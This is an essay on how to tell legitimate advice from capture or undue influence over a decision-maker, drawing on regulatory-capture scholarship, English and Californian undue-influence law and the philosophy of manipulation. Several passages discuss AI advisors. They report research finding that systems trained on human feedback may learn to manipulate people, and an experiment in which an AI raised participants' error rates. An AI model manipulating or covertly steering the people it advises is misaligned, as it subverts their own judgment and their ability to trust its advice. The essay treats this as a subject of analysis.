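# Distinguishing legitimate advisory influence from capture of a decision-maker

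## What it means for an advisor to capture a decision-maker

People in power rarely decide alone. Ministers consult officials and economists, chief executives consult lawyers and management consultants, and both now consult AI systems. Advice is meant to change decisions, and a leader who took none would usually decide worse. But even when the information is sound, an advisor, whether a person or an AI system, can come to direct decisions that the leader still signs. Political scientists and economists call this capture when it happens to a government agency, and the term also fits a single decision-maker, with some adjustment.

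The *principal* is the person who makes the decision and whom the advisor ought to serve. The *advisor* is a person or an AI system that informs or recommends but has no formal power to decide. *Influence* is any difference, good or bad, that the advisor makes to what the principal believes, wants or decides. *Capture* is a lasting condition in which the advisor's influence has displaced the principal's own direction of the decisions. Capture is much harder to detect than to define, whether from the inside or the outside.

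### A minister who always asks the same advisor

Suppose a finance minister consults the same advisor before every major decision, including those on the budget, tax rates, borrowing and bank rescues. She came from regional politics and has no training in economics. Over three years, she has followed the advisor's recommendation in thirty-eight of forty such decisions. The advisor could be an economist or an AI system.

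Thirty-eight out of forty is compatible with excellent service, even if it looks alarming. Suppose every decision has one right and one wrong option. The minister alone would choose correctly 60 times in 100 and the advisor 90 times, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will then disagree on 42 decisions in 100, with the advisor right in 36 of them and the minister in 6. Unless she can recognise those six, she does best to defer every time. The advisor then changes 42 per cent of her decisions, and she gets 90 right instead of 60. If she overruled the advisor in a random half of their disagreements to show independence, she would get 75 right.

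A low rate of agreement would not be reassuring either. An advisor with a stake in one bank has no reason to distort advice on taxes or pensions. The advisor could give scrupulous advice on thirty-nine decisions, be overruled on several of them, and distort only the decision about the rescue. One distorted decision may fall short of capture, which is a lasting condition, but the rate of agreement would not reveal even that. It does not measure whose purposes the decisions serve, or whether the minister could still direct them to other purposes if she wanted to.

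### Where the word comes from

According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Capture, Ancient and Modern*, the suspicion that private interests bend public office dates back to ancient Greece, and academics coined the term "regulatory capture" in the mid-twentieth century. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) discuss an early piece of evidence, a letter from 1892. In it Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one observer, possibly an interested one, expected this. But it inspired the political scientists Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein, who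 developed the theory of capture in the 1950s.

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in his 1971 essay "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Historians and political scientists had already begun this line of argument, as an anniversary essay in ProMarket (2021) notes, but Stigler put it more starkly, claiming that industries acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Three years later the legal scholar Richard Posner, in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), called capture "a poor term but one that will do for now". About forty years after that, Posner, by then a judge, suggested retiring the term, a proposal that Wallach finds sensible in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. Posner argued that firms now mostly try to weaken regulation rather than use it against competitors. The word "capture" also suggests a seizure, whereas Olney had described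 a slow drift, which better fits an advisor's influence on a minister.

### Why a benefit does not prove capture

Stigler also proposed working out a regulation's purpose from who gains and who loses by it. He wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". By this reasoning, if established firms profit from a rule, they must have wanted it and got it.

Carpenter and Moss regard this inference as one of the main weaknesses of the research that followed. They cite Roger Noll, another scholar of regulation, who warned that the method is close to a tautology. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. An industry's gain can also come from bureaucratic drift, coincidence, a mistake, or a rule that serves the public and happens to suit the industry.

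The inference can be badly wrong, as a 1927 decision by the US Federal Radio Commission shows. The commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which kept newcomers out, and later writers cited the decision as a classic case of capture. David Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the record and found engineers who feared interference, manufacturers who feared that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs who did not want to give up frequencies. The broadcasters disagreed among themselves, and Wallach reports that some of them gave expansion its strongest support. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter put the evidence for capture at "essentially zero".

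Anyone who examines the minister's advisor can make the same mistake. An advisor whose advice prevails nearly always gains something, such as a renewed contract, standing in the ministry, or the pleasure of seeing a favourite theory applied. If the advisor is an AI, the company behind it gains a loyal customer. By Stigler's method, every advisor whose advice prevailed would count as having captured the decision-maker.

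### Carpenter and Moss's definition

Carpenter and Moss set out to make the accusation harder to bring. On their definition, regulatory capture is a result or a process that turns regulation, in law or in application, away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry. It must do so consistently or repeatedly, and it must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore supply three things:

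- a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning an account of what the public interest required that evidence or argument could defeat;
- a shift of policy away from the public interest, so understood, and toward the special interest;
- action and intent by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The model of the public interest is hard to define, since almost any policy can be defended as serving the public. In a ProMarket essay, Carpenter suggests using the purposes written into statutes as one workable model and checking whether policy has departed from them. Intent is hardly easier to prove. Carpenter and Moss's best American candidate for capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled which airlines could enter the market, and even there they concede that proof of what the airlines did and intended "remains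 elusive".

Moss and Carpenter also insist that capture comes in degrees. Capture is *strong* when it does so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with a wholly new policy and agency. It is *weak* when the special interest reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public with a net gain. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss due to capture, and *η* the smallest net benefit that would justify having the regulation. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if *B* − *K* ≥ *η*. Capture is strong if *B* − *K* − *C* < *η*. For example, if the benefits are 100, the costs 60 and the threshold zero, capture is strong when the loss exceeds 40.

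Motive does not affect this calculation. Carpenter and Moss accept the odd consequence that an agency could act entirely in an industry's service and still be only weakly captured, as long as the public was better off overall. The consequence is less odd when applied to the minister, since an advisor who cares only about his own ends may still leave her deciding better than she would with no advisor. The degree of capture also affects the remedy. Engstrom, in *Corralling Capture*, says that strong capture might justify getting rid of whole agencies, whereas weak capture calls for adjustments to how they work. For the minister, the equivalents would be dismissing the advisor, or keeping him and adding checks.

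### From an agency to one principal

In the minister's case, the advisor takes the place of the industry in the definition. The minister has invited her advisor in, whereas an industry lobbies from outside. Long private conversations and a shared way of seeing problems are therefore weak evidence of capture, since the advisor's job consists largely of them. They are weak evidence even when the decision-maker is a regulator. Baxter argues in *Understanding Regulatory Capture* that bank supervision is hard to imagine without constant contact between regulators and banks, and that some influence is both inevitable and desirable.

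The principal's interests then take the place of the public interest. An accuser can ask the principal what she wants, but her answer is less reliable if the advisor helped to form it. The accuser therefore still needs a defeasible model of her interests, meaning one that could be shown to be wrong. For example, the model might be that a minister wants to hold down the cost of debt over ten years without cutting pensions, as she told voters before she met the advisor. Hindsight cannot replace such a model. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, observes that "bad outcomes are not proof of bad policy", because policies only make outcomes more or less likely. If the minister locks in a long loan on the advisor's recommendation and interest rates then fall, she has lost money, but the recommendation may still have been sound.

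Georgetown Law's *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* sketches the usual analysis of regulatory capture, in which the legislature is the principal and the agency is an agent it can monitor only imperfectly. The minister, unlike a private client, is both her advisor's principal and an agent of parliament and the public. Her interests as principal therefore include those of her office, which may conflict with her personal interests.

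The next element is the shift in decisions. Engstrom stresses that every claim of capture rests on a counterfactual, a picture of what policy would have looked like otherwise. For the minister, the better comparison is with what she would have decided on advice of equal competence that aims only at her interests. Comparing her decisions with those she would have made alone is wrong because it also counts shifts that help her. By that measure, an advisor who is right 90 times in 100 produces 42 shifts in every 100 decisions, and 36 of them do her good. Advice has *slant* when it systematically departs from what the principal's interests support, whether or not anyone intends it. The good advisor still errs ten times in 100. If those errors fall in all directions, there is no slant, but if all ten favour the banks, there very probably is.

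The requirement of intent is hard to apply to AI advisors, and it can be hard to apply even to humans. Kwak describes a "cultural capture" in which regulators lean toward the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. This can happen without bribes, and the regulators may not notice it. Kwak grants that it is not necessarily capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense. With an AI advisor, it may be unclear whether the system has intentions at all, and its developer may have intended only to make a product that people like. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concludes that it cannot be ruled out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes one way this might happen. Developers commonly train models on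 human feedback, rewarding the answers that people rate highly, and this may also reward manipulation. The minister's decisions could then move steadily in one direction without anyone intending it.

Baxter's approach doesn't require intent. He considers influence undesirable when one party's share of it has grown out of balance with the others'. That suits an AI advisor better, but it brings back the problem of the thirty-eight decisions out of forty, because we have to specify what the influence is out of proportion to. Without intent, we need another criterion to distinguish capture from ordinary persuasion.

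Four signs may indicate that an advisor has captured a minister. A *concealed agenda* is an aim that shapes the advice, is unknown to the minister, and would change how she weighs the advice if she knew of it. *Cultivated dependence* occurs when the advisor's conduct makes her rely on the advice, meaning act on it without fully checking it, more than its quality warrants. *Crowding out* is the loss of other sources she could have used to check the advisor, such as the ministry's own forecasters. The fourth is divergence from her *reflective interests*, which are what she would endorse after informed reflection that the advisor does not control. The signs need not appear together. For example, a perfectly candid advisor may crowd out the forecasters just by being better than they are.

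### Two ways of getting it wrong

Colleagues who worry about the minister can mistake good counsel for capture, or they can miss a capture that is real.

A false alarm about capture can deprive a decision-maker of good advice. If the minister's colleagues force out the advisor in the example, she goes from 90 right decisions in 100 back to 60, and the next advisor learns that it is dangerous to be persuasive. False alarms are also likely, because the people who raise them often have a grievance. Baxter compares the charge of capture to a beaten boxer's complaint that he "wuz robbed", which he will make even when the judges scored the fight correctly. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, argues from data on 41 US Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents that those who lose a policy fight apply the label differently from those who win. Wallach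 adds that the charge spares the accuser from having to show what is wrong with the policy, since anyone who defends it can be dismissed as a tool of the special interest. A minister who denies that her advisor has captured her can be dismissed in the same way. The record may not clear her either, as Wallach notes that illegitimate capture and winning the argument fairly would look the same in the data of one study of rulemaking.

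Undetected capture does little harm at first and more with every decision. Voters hold the minister to account for choices she is no longer really making, and she is the person best placed to notice, but her own judgment has shifted. Kwak's study of American bank regulation before the crisis of 2007–2009 suggests how large the harm can be. Over two decades, several agencies adopted policies that the financial sector wanted, including lower capital requirements for complex securities. Critics contested several of the policies at the time. In 2003 one agency received more than 2,700 comment letters on its plan to override state laws. Excluding form letters, most opposed the plan, but the agency kept the core of it. Kwak does not claim to prove capture, because a reasonable official could have believed the arguments for deregulation. Many of these policies nonetheless contributed to the crisis.

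Carpenter and Moss accept that their high standard for diagnosing capture will miss some real cases, because they think over-diagnosis is currently far more common. For scholars that is a defensible choice, especially when the usual prescription after a diagnosis of capture was to abolish the regulation. The minister's colleagues have milder options, and how sure they need to be depends on which one they are considering. Let *p* be the probability that the advisor has captured the minister, *F* the harm from acting against a good advisor and *M* the harm from leaving a real capture alone. If the action would cure the capture, it is worth taking when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). Suppose a missed capture does 19 units of harm. If seeking a second opinion does 1 unit of harm when the advisor is good, it is worth doing when *p* is above 5 per cent. If dismissing a good advisor does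 19 units of harm, dismissal is worth it only when *p* is above 50 per cent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation by AI systems and separate it from legitimate influence. It describes manipulation as influence toward a goal without the target's full awareness or understanding, and contrasts this with rational persuasion by honest argument. The experiments it collects found large effects of both helpful and harmful influence. In one, 2,190 people discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI system for three turns, and their belief in it fell by 16.5 percentage points. The effect persisted two months later, and the report classes it as arguably beneficial. In another, a test of sabotage with 108 participants, half an hour with an AI system raised their error rate by 40 points. The report also warns that measures against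 manipulation will probably curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications, so the harm from mistaking legitimate influence for capture would be spread over everyone who uses the system.

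## How courts separate trusted advice from undue influence

Under the English doctrine of *undue influence*, a court can cancel a gift or contract that one person obtained by misusing influence over another. Judges were applying this doctrine to private dealings long before political scientists wrote about capture. People sign away houses and savings on the advice of someone they trust, such as a priest, a solicitor or a husband. Usually the signature reflects a real decision, but sometimes it does not, even though nobody forged or forced it. In 1807 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, said that the question was not whether the giver knew what she was doing but "how the intention was produced", and judges still quote him.

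### Actual and presumed undue influence

The leading modern case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which lawyers call *Etridge (No 2)*. In it, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for her husband's business debts and later said he had obtained her signature by undue influence. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025), an article updated for a Supreme Court decision of June 2025, still lists *Etridge* among the most prominent authorities.

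Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, noted that people try to influence one another all the time. The law restricts only the means they use. Influence is undue when the consent it produces "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He thought it impossible to be more precise, because people acquire and use influence in too many ways.

In a case of *actual* undue influence, the complainant must prove the misconduct, typically threats, bullying or deception. The two people need not have had an earlier relationship. For example, an advisor might get the minister to approve a bank rescue by threatening to publish her medical records. Her colleagues would easily recognise this as undue influence.

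Presumed undue influence arises from a relationship in which one person has come to rely on another's guidance. Lord Nicholls pointed out that such a person may agree to whatever the other proposes without any pressure, so the trusted person can quietly put his own interests first. Direct evidence of this is scarce, so judges infer it from the circumstances. Lord Clyde, in the same case, disliked the labels "actual" and "presumed" because he thought they confused what undue influence is with how a claimant proves it. He said that by the end of a trial, the court will have found whether the influence was undue.

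### How the presumption works

The person who alleges undue influence has to prove it. According to the House of Lords, she will normally have done enough, unless the other side produces satisfactory evidence to the contrary, if she proves that:

- she placed trust and confidence in the other person, or he had gained an ascendancy over her;
- the transaction calls for explanation, meaning that the ordinary motives of people in such a relationship do not readily account for it.

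The *evidential burden* then shifts to the trusted person, who has to produce evidence against the inference that he abused his position. If he produces none, he will probably lose. In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), an impoverished father persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance for his mortgage debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure, but the father never came to court to explain himself, and the children won.

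Judges presume influence in some relationships, including solicitor and client, doctor and patient, and parent and child, and hear no evidence against it. They presume that the influence was abused only if the transaction calls for an explanation. Without that requirement, Lord Nicholls observed, the law would treat as suspect every child's Christmas present to a parent and every client's agreement to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees. The worse the transaction is for the person who trusted the other, the stronger the explanation has to be.

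Judges used to ask for "manifest disadvantage" instead, which caused years of trouble in cases about wives' guarantees. A wife who guarantees her husband's overdraft formally gets nothing in return, but the family may live on what his business earns. The House of Lords dropped the phrase and held that an ordinary guarantee of this kind does not call for explanation. It also confirmed that a claimant who can prove misuse of influence may succeed even if the bargain was fair, because disadvantage is not part of the wrong.

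The minister's agreement with her advisor on thirty-eight of forty decisions would easily establish trust, but her colleagues would also need to identify a decision that the ordinary motives of a finance minister do not explain. Borrowing for longer when interest rates are low would not qualify. Rescuing a bank on far better terms than similar banks received would qualify if the bank also paid the advisor. He would then have to explain his advice, and he might do so convincingly, for instance by showing that the bank's failure would have caused two others to fail. Unlike Stigler, a judge would treat the bank's gain only as a reason to ask the advisor for an explanation.

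### A greedy advisor and an honest one

In *Tate v Williamson* (1866), an Oxford undergraduate sold his estate to his financial adviser for half its value, then drank himself to death at twenty-four. His executors asked the court to undo the sale, and Lord Chelmsford did so. Courts do not undo a sale between strangers merely because the price was low, but someone who buys from a person he advises must meet a higher standard. In *Etridge*, Lord Hobhouse gave the example of a solicitor who buys a client's property. If the client challenges the sale, the solicitor must show that the price was fair and that the client agreed freely, knowing the true facts. The undergraduate's adviser could hardly have shown that half the estate's value was a fair price.

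*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) is harder, because nobody in it behaved badly. According to Ridge's *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence* (2003), Miss Allcard admired a clergyman, Mr Nihill, who became her confessor. She joined the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood he had founded with Miss Skinner, its Lady Superior. Under the sisterhood's rule of poverty, she gave Miss Skinner everything she owned. Most of the money went to charitable work in London, and Miss Allcard helped spend it. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that she had joined in 1871 and left in 1879, and that evidence at the trial showed her to be unusually intelligent. After leaving, she became a Roman Catholic and later sued for the return of her property.

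She lost at trial and again in the Court of Appeal. Two of the three appeal judges held that she could have recovered at least part of her property if she had not waited too long, and the third, Lord Justice Cotton, would have given her part of it despite the delay. All three accepted that Miss Skinner and Mr Nihill had acted entirely properly. Neither had deceived her or taken any of the money for themselves, and the only pressure they had put on her was that of the vows and rules.

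The presumption of undue influence arose from Miss Allcard's position in the sisterhood. One rule told the sisters to hear their Superior's voice as the voice of God. Another forbade them to seek advice from outsiders without the Superior's consent. Miss Allcard had given away all she had while living under those rules, and Miss Skinner could not show that Miss Allcard had acted independently. Lord Justice Lindley said that Miss Allcard made the gifts "under a pressure which, whilst it lasted, the plaintiff could not resist". The pressure came from her training, her promises and her own devotion.

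An advisor can therefore have undue influence without bad faith or personal gain. This counts against requiring intent for capture, as Carpenter and Moss do for regulators. *Allcard* alone would be weak support, since Miss Allcard lost and the judges' remarks on what she might have recovered did not affect the result. But English judges have since decided a case on this principle.

The giver in the Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002) was Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies who had come to depend on a neighbour, Susan Osborn. She did his shopping and made sure he had two meals a day. He raised the idea of a gift several times, and at first she politely said nothing. In September 1999, in hospital, he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money, and he died that November. The investments came to £297,005, almost 92 per cent of his liquid assets. Nobody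 had told him the total, or had warned him that the sale would leave him owing nearly £50,000 in tax, with only about £27,000 in cash to pay it.

The trial judge found that the gift was Pritler's own idea and let it stand, but the appeal judges cancelled it because he had never given it full, free and informed thought. Osborn's barrister argued that she had done nothing sinister. Sir Martin Nourse replied that blameless conduct would not be a defence, and that hers was not blameless anyway, since she had lied to the family's solicitors after Pritler's death. Because a gift can be cancelled even when it was the giver's own idea, the minister's advisor likewise could not clear himself merely by showing that the minister always raised the subject first.

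### When independent advice helps

The recipient can rebut the presumption by showing that the gift was the giver's "pure, voluntary, well-understood act", in the words of the High Court of Australia in *Johnson v Buttress* (1936). The most common way to show this is with evidence that the giver took independent advice, although courts do not always require it. But a meeting with an outside advisor may achieve very little. In one of the *Etridge* appeals, Mrs Wallace alleged that she had spent three or four minutes at the office of the bank's own solicitor, signed where he told her to, and left.

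The first requirement is that the outside advisor knows enough to be useful. Lord Nicholls set out a minimum for solicitors who advise wives in this position. The solicitor should meet the wife without her husband and explain in plain language that she could lose her home or go bankrupt. He should go through the size of the debt and the terms of the new loan, ask what other assets could repay it, and tell her the decision is hers alone. He cannot do this from the paperwork she is about to sign, so the bank has to send him the relevant financial information, with the husband's consent. If the husband refuses, the deal cannot go ahead.

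A person can fully understand a transaction and still be under someone's influence, so information alone is not enough. The House of Lords treats whether outside advice had "an emancipating effect" as a question of fact in each case. Lord Hobhouse called it a fallacy to confuse guarding against incomprehension with guarding against undue influence. He also observed that a solicitor's involvement had often been a formality, or had even reinforced the husband's wishes.

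Judges and scholars disagree about whether the person must follow the advice. The trial judge in *Allcard* thought not, though he accepted that Miss Allcard would have rejected any warning as a temptation from the devil. A leading textbook argues that advice counts only if it affected the decision, which is hard to show when the person ignored it. Ridge points out that, taken literally, this would make the requirement useless, since people who follow a warning never make the gift and so never end up in court. She argues that proper advice should be enough, even if the giver disregarded it, when the recipient acted in good faith and gained nothing, but that the giver must at least have taken the advice seriously if the recipient profited. That seems right, and it fits the House of Lords' view that a wife may enter a financially unwise transaction for her own reasons, and that her solicitor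 should refuse to act only if she is obviously suffering a grievous wrong.

The minister may have a second opinion from her ministry's forecasters on file for every decision. That opinion is worth about as much as Mrs Wallace's few minutes if the forecasters worked from the advisor's assumptions or presented their paper while he sat beside her. It is worth more if they had the full figures and saw her alone, and if she could say afterwards what would have changed her mind, even if she disagreed with them.

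The Lords also decided when a bank must take precautions, and set the threshold far below that for finding undue influence. A bank must act, even if it suspects nothing, whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts, and more generally whenever the relationship between guarantor and debtor is not commercial. Lord Nicholls justified this because the precautions burden the bank so little, and Lord Hobhouse added that a bank that knows of a greater risk must do more. The minister's colleagues can likewise ask for a second opinion on every large decision without accusing anyone.

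### California's four factors

Section 15610.70 of FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will, causes the person to act or refrain from acting, and results in inequity. Under the statute, courts must consider all four factors below. The right-hand column gives possible equivalents for the minister.

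| Factor | Evidence that the statute mentions | The minister's case |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of the victim | Illness, age, education, emotional distress, isolation, dependency; whether the influencer knew of it | She has no training in economics, and the advisor knows it |
| Apparent authority of the influencer | Status as a fiduciary, relative, carer, lawyer, spiritual adviser or expert | He has a reputation for being right |
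| Actions or tactics | Control over information or contacts; affection or intimidation; haste and secrecy | He delivers the rescue plan an hour before markets open |
| Equity of the result | Economic consequences; divergence from earlier intentions; value given compared with services received | The plan breaks a promise that she made to voters before she met him |

Under California's statute, an unfair result is necessary but not sufficient to prove undue influence. The definition includes inequity, but the statute also provides that evidence of an inequitable result, "without more", is insufficient proof. English law does not require the transaction to have been disadvantageous. If an advisor bullied a minister into adopting a fair policy, he might have exercised undue influence by the English test but not by the Californian one.

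Vulnerability and apparent authority are also less helpful than the other factors for judging an advisor to someone in power. Both will be present in almost any useful advisory relationship, because people seek advice from those who know more than they do. The judgment therefore has to depend mostly on tactics and results.

The factors came from work on the abuse of vulnerable adults. Quinn and Heisler (2019), in *Undue Influence*, trace them to a 2010 study that compared legal writing with the social services literature and found similar features in both. The study recommended a screening tool for adult protective services staff, who are likely to see undue influence before most other professionals do. The new definition took effect in January 2014, and an 1872 definition still governs contract disputes. The drafters designed the list for people very different from a minister supported by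 a department, so a low score on vulnerability should not reassure her colleagues much.

### Impaired judgment or wrongful conduct

Legal scholars disagree about what justifies cancelling these transactions. Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argue that it is the weaker party's impaired judgment, while Rick Bigwood argues that it is the stronger party's conduct. Ridge agrees with Bigwood.

Birks and Chin have good support in *Allcard*, where the judges found no misconduct but thought the gifts open to challenge. A letter in The Spectator in July 1887 quoted Lord Justice Cotton's view that Miss Allcard was not in the fullest sense "a free agent". Bigwood also has support in the case, because Lord Justice Bowen said that Miss Allcard had an absolute right to dispose of her property and described the rule as "a fetter placed on the conscience of the recipient". In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls said that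 undue influence has a connotation of impropriety.

Ridge supports the conduct view by arguing that Miss Allcard knew what she was doing. On this view, courts cancel such gifts because abuse of trust is easy to commit and hard to prove, so people in trusted positions must meet a high standard whether or not they abused that trust. Ridge discusses a 2002 Australian case in which Mrs Hartigan gave a farm, her only substantial asset, to the Hare Krishna movement. The judge found that nobody had tried to deceive or overbear her, but he still cancelled the gift, holding that the movement's representatives should have corrected her misunderstanding of its teachings and arranged independent advice.

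This saves the conduct theory but makes "conduct" mean something much weaker than exploitation. If failing to arrange advice is wrongful, an honest person can be at fault without suspecting it. Bigwood himself includes in the complaint both the breach of trust and the loss of independence it caused the weaker party. Ridge regards the two themes as complementary but holds that the standard of conduct is the real basis of the doctrine.

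The theories give different answers in the minister's case. Suppose her advisor is scrupulous. He has nothing to gain, explains his assumptions and keeps urging her to consult the forecasters. Yet after three years she cannot form a view without him, and she postpones decisions when he is ill. Under Birks and Chin's theory, something is wrong here. It is much harder to find anything wrong under Bigwood's, because it is unclear what else the advisor should have done. Suppose instead that the minister is alert and often overrules her advisor, but he conceals a stake in one bank and slants his advice on its rescue. His conduct is plainly wrong, although she can still judge for herself and lacks only the knowledge of his stake.

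Capture looks more like impaired judgment than misconduct, but heavy deference does not prove impairment. A minister who follows her advisor because she has checked his record and concluded that he is usually right is using her judgment. Whether she is captured depends on whether she could still decide against him if she had a reason to. Her two decisions against him are some evidence that she could, unless he did not care about either.

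The conduct theory has a practical advantage because colleagues can investigate what an advisor disclosed but can only guess at the minister's state of mind. It is harder to apply to an AI advisor, which may have no conscience to bind, so the duty would have to fall on the people who built the system or brought it into the ministry.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Courts deal with undue influence after the event, and usually after the influence has ended. Miss Allcard sued once she had left the sisterhood. Pritler never complained, and his cousin went to court after he died. The minister still trusts her advisor, so she is unlikely to complain. Her decisions are also hard to reverse. A court can order the return of a farm, but a government can't take back a bank rescue two years later, after depositors and other banks have relied on it.

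The cases also concern what people do with their own property, usually through a gift or contract. The House of Lords could leave a wife free to risk her home because it belonged to her. A minister risks public money, and even if she were free of her advisor's influence, she would not be entitled to make an unwise decision for private reasons.

Most transactions in undue influence cases stand out, such as a gift of nearly all of someone's savings. An advisor to a finance minister could be less conspicuous by tilting forty decisions slightly towards the banks. The minister's ordinary motives might explain each decision, so only the series as a whole would need explaining, and courts rarely have to examine such a series.

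Fair terms are also harder to establish for a bank rescue. The undergraduate's estate had a market value, and the court could see that he had received half of it. Competent economists may disagree about whether the terms of a rescue were generous at all. The minister's colleagues could then fail to show that the decision called for explanation, so the advisor would never have to give one.

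## When a concealed aim makes advice illegitimate

An advisor who hides a stake in a bank from the minister plainly wrongs her. But all advisors keep some motives to themselves, and most of these do no harm. The minister's colleagues need to know which hidden motives make advice illegitimate.

### What counts as a concealed agenda

An aim counts as a concealed agenda only if it shapes the advice, the principal doesn't know about it, and she would weigh the advice differently if she did.

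Many undisclosed motives have no bearing on whether advice is legitimate. A minister's advisor may have taken the job because he plans to write a memoir, for example. The minister might be annoyed to learn this, but it gives her no reason to doubt his debt forecasts. The memoir becomes a concealed agenda if he starts recommending dramatic decisions because they would make a better book.

An open bias is not a concealed agenda, even if it slants the advice badly. An advisor who spent twenty years writing newspaper columns against public borrowing will probably tell the minister to borrow less. The minister knows this and can allow for it or ask someone else. An honest mistake involves no hidden aim either. An advisor who misreads a balance sheet and recommends an unnecessary rescue will normally admit the error once someone shows it to him.

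An advisor who owns shares in a bank may give the same advice he would have given without them. In that case he has no concealed agenda, since the shares did not shape his advice, but it is hard for him to know that. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, cites research suggesting that conflicts of interest distort advice more often through unconscious motives than through deliberate corruption. The advisor should therefore tell the minister about the shares whether or not he believes they affect him.

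### The disclosure test

The third condition tests whether the principal would weigh the advice differently if she learned the concealed aim. The weight she gives the advice can change a great deal even when her decision stays the same.

Suppose the minister thinks a bank rescue is as likely to be justified as not. An advisor with no stake recommends 90 in 100 justified rescues and 10 in 100 unjustified ones, so his recommendation should raise her confidence from 50 to 90 per cent. An advisor with shares in the bank recommends every justified rescue and 70 in 100 unjustified ones, so his recommendation should raise it to only 59 per cent. She might still approve the rescue, but she would probably look for more evidence first. Knowing an advisor's aim can also make some of his advice more convincing. If the shareholder advises *against* the rescue, she can be certain that it is unjustified,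 because he never opposes a justified one.

The decision-maker must also be able to justify changing how much weight she gives the advice. If she would trust a forecast less after learning that the advisor is saving for a boat, the mistake is hers, and her loss of trust should not count in the test.

A benevolent aim can fail the test too. Suppose the advisor believes that the minister will never forgive herself if she cuts pensions. He tells her that the bond market will punish the cut, though he privately thinks the risk is small, and he never mentions his real concern. He gains nothing by this, but if she knew what he was doing, she would stop treating his warning as an estimate of the risk. If he had told her that she would regret the cut, she could have replied that the budget mattered more than her peace of mind.

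The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) discusses a more sympathetic case. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner, and a friend manipulates her to keep her from going back. The friend may well do right on balance, though it would have been better to help her without manipulation. Massimo Renzo argues that even this friend imposes an end on her, that of reaching her own goal. The minister's advisor has a much weaker excuse, because the minister had made no resolution for him to protect and he could have spoken frankly.

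Some well-meant hidden aims are harmless. Suppose an advisor shows the minister all his calculations because he secretly hopes to teach her economics. He would lose nothing if she found out.

### Whether manipulation requires concealment

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. They disagree about how to define it, and some regard it as a cluster concept with no single defining feature. Much of the disagreement is about whether a manipulator has to hide something.

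Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits framing effects, such as patients' greater willingness to have an operation when a surgeon describes it as having a 90 per cent survival rate instead of a 10 per cent fatality rate. It fits advisors less well, because a minister who asks for advice knows that her advisor is trying to affect her decision.

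Radim Bělohrad and Gregory Whitfield both define manipulation by the influencer's concealed intentions. For Bělohrad, manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Whitfield's manipulator tries to change what someone wants or does by methods that obscure his intentions and let him deny them. Both definitions fit Iago, who in Shakespeare's *Othello* persuades Othello that his wife is unfaithful. Othello knows that Iago is influencing him but not that Iago wants to destroy him, and Iago's plan depends on Othello not finding out. An advisor with a secret stake in a bank is in Iago's position on a smaller scale.

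In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) objects that people commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulation, though both are often transparent. A child nagging for ice cream makes both the influence and the intention obvious, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants. Whitfield sometimes requires only that the manipulator could plausibly deny his intentions. The child's denial would not convince anyone, and Noggle asks to whom a denial must be plausible and how plausible it must be.

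On another view, manipulation is a kind of trickery. In Noggle's original 1996 version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them, for example by causing a false belief or undeserved guilt. Claudia Mills says that manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. The trickery view explains what Iago does to Othello's mind in more detail than hidden intent can, and it covers guilt trips when the guilt is undeserved. It has more trouble with nagging, which need not deceive anyone. Noggle has since suggested that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, which is also a kind of mistake. Some parents who give in to nagging do make that mistake, but a parent who decides that ten minutes of quiet is worth the price of an ice cream has made no obvious mistake.

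Renzo (2025) defines manipulation as intentional interference with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. If the advisor frightens the minister into a rescue that happens to be justified, this can still count as manipulation under Renzo's definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Renzo's view is hard to assess until we know which of the many kinds of reasons matter. For example, a minister facing an election has personal reasons that may conflict with her reasons as guardian of public money. An advisor could interfere with her response to one set while helping her respond to the other.

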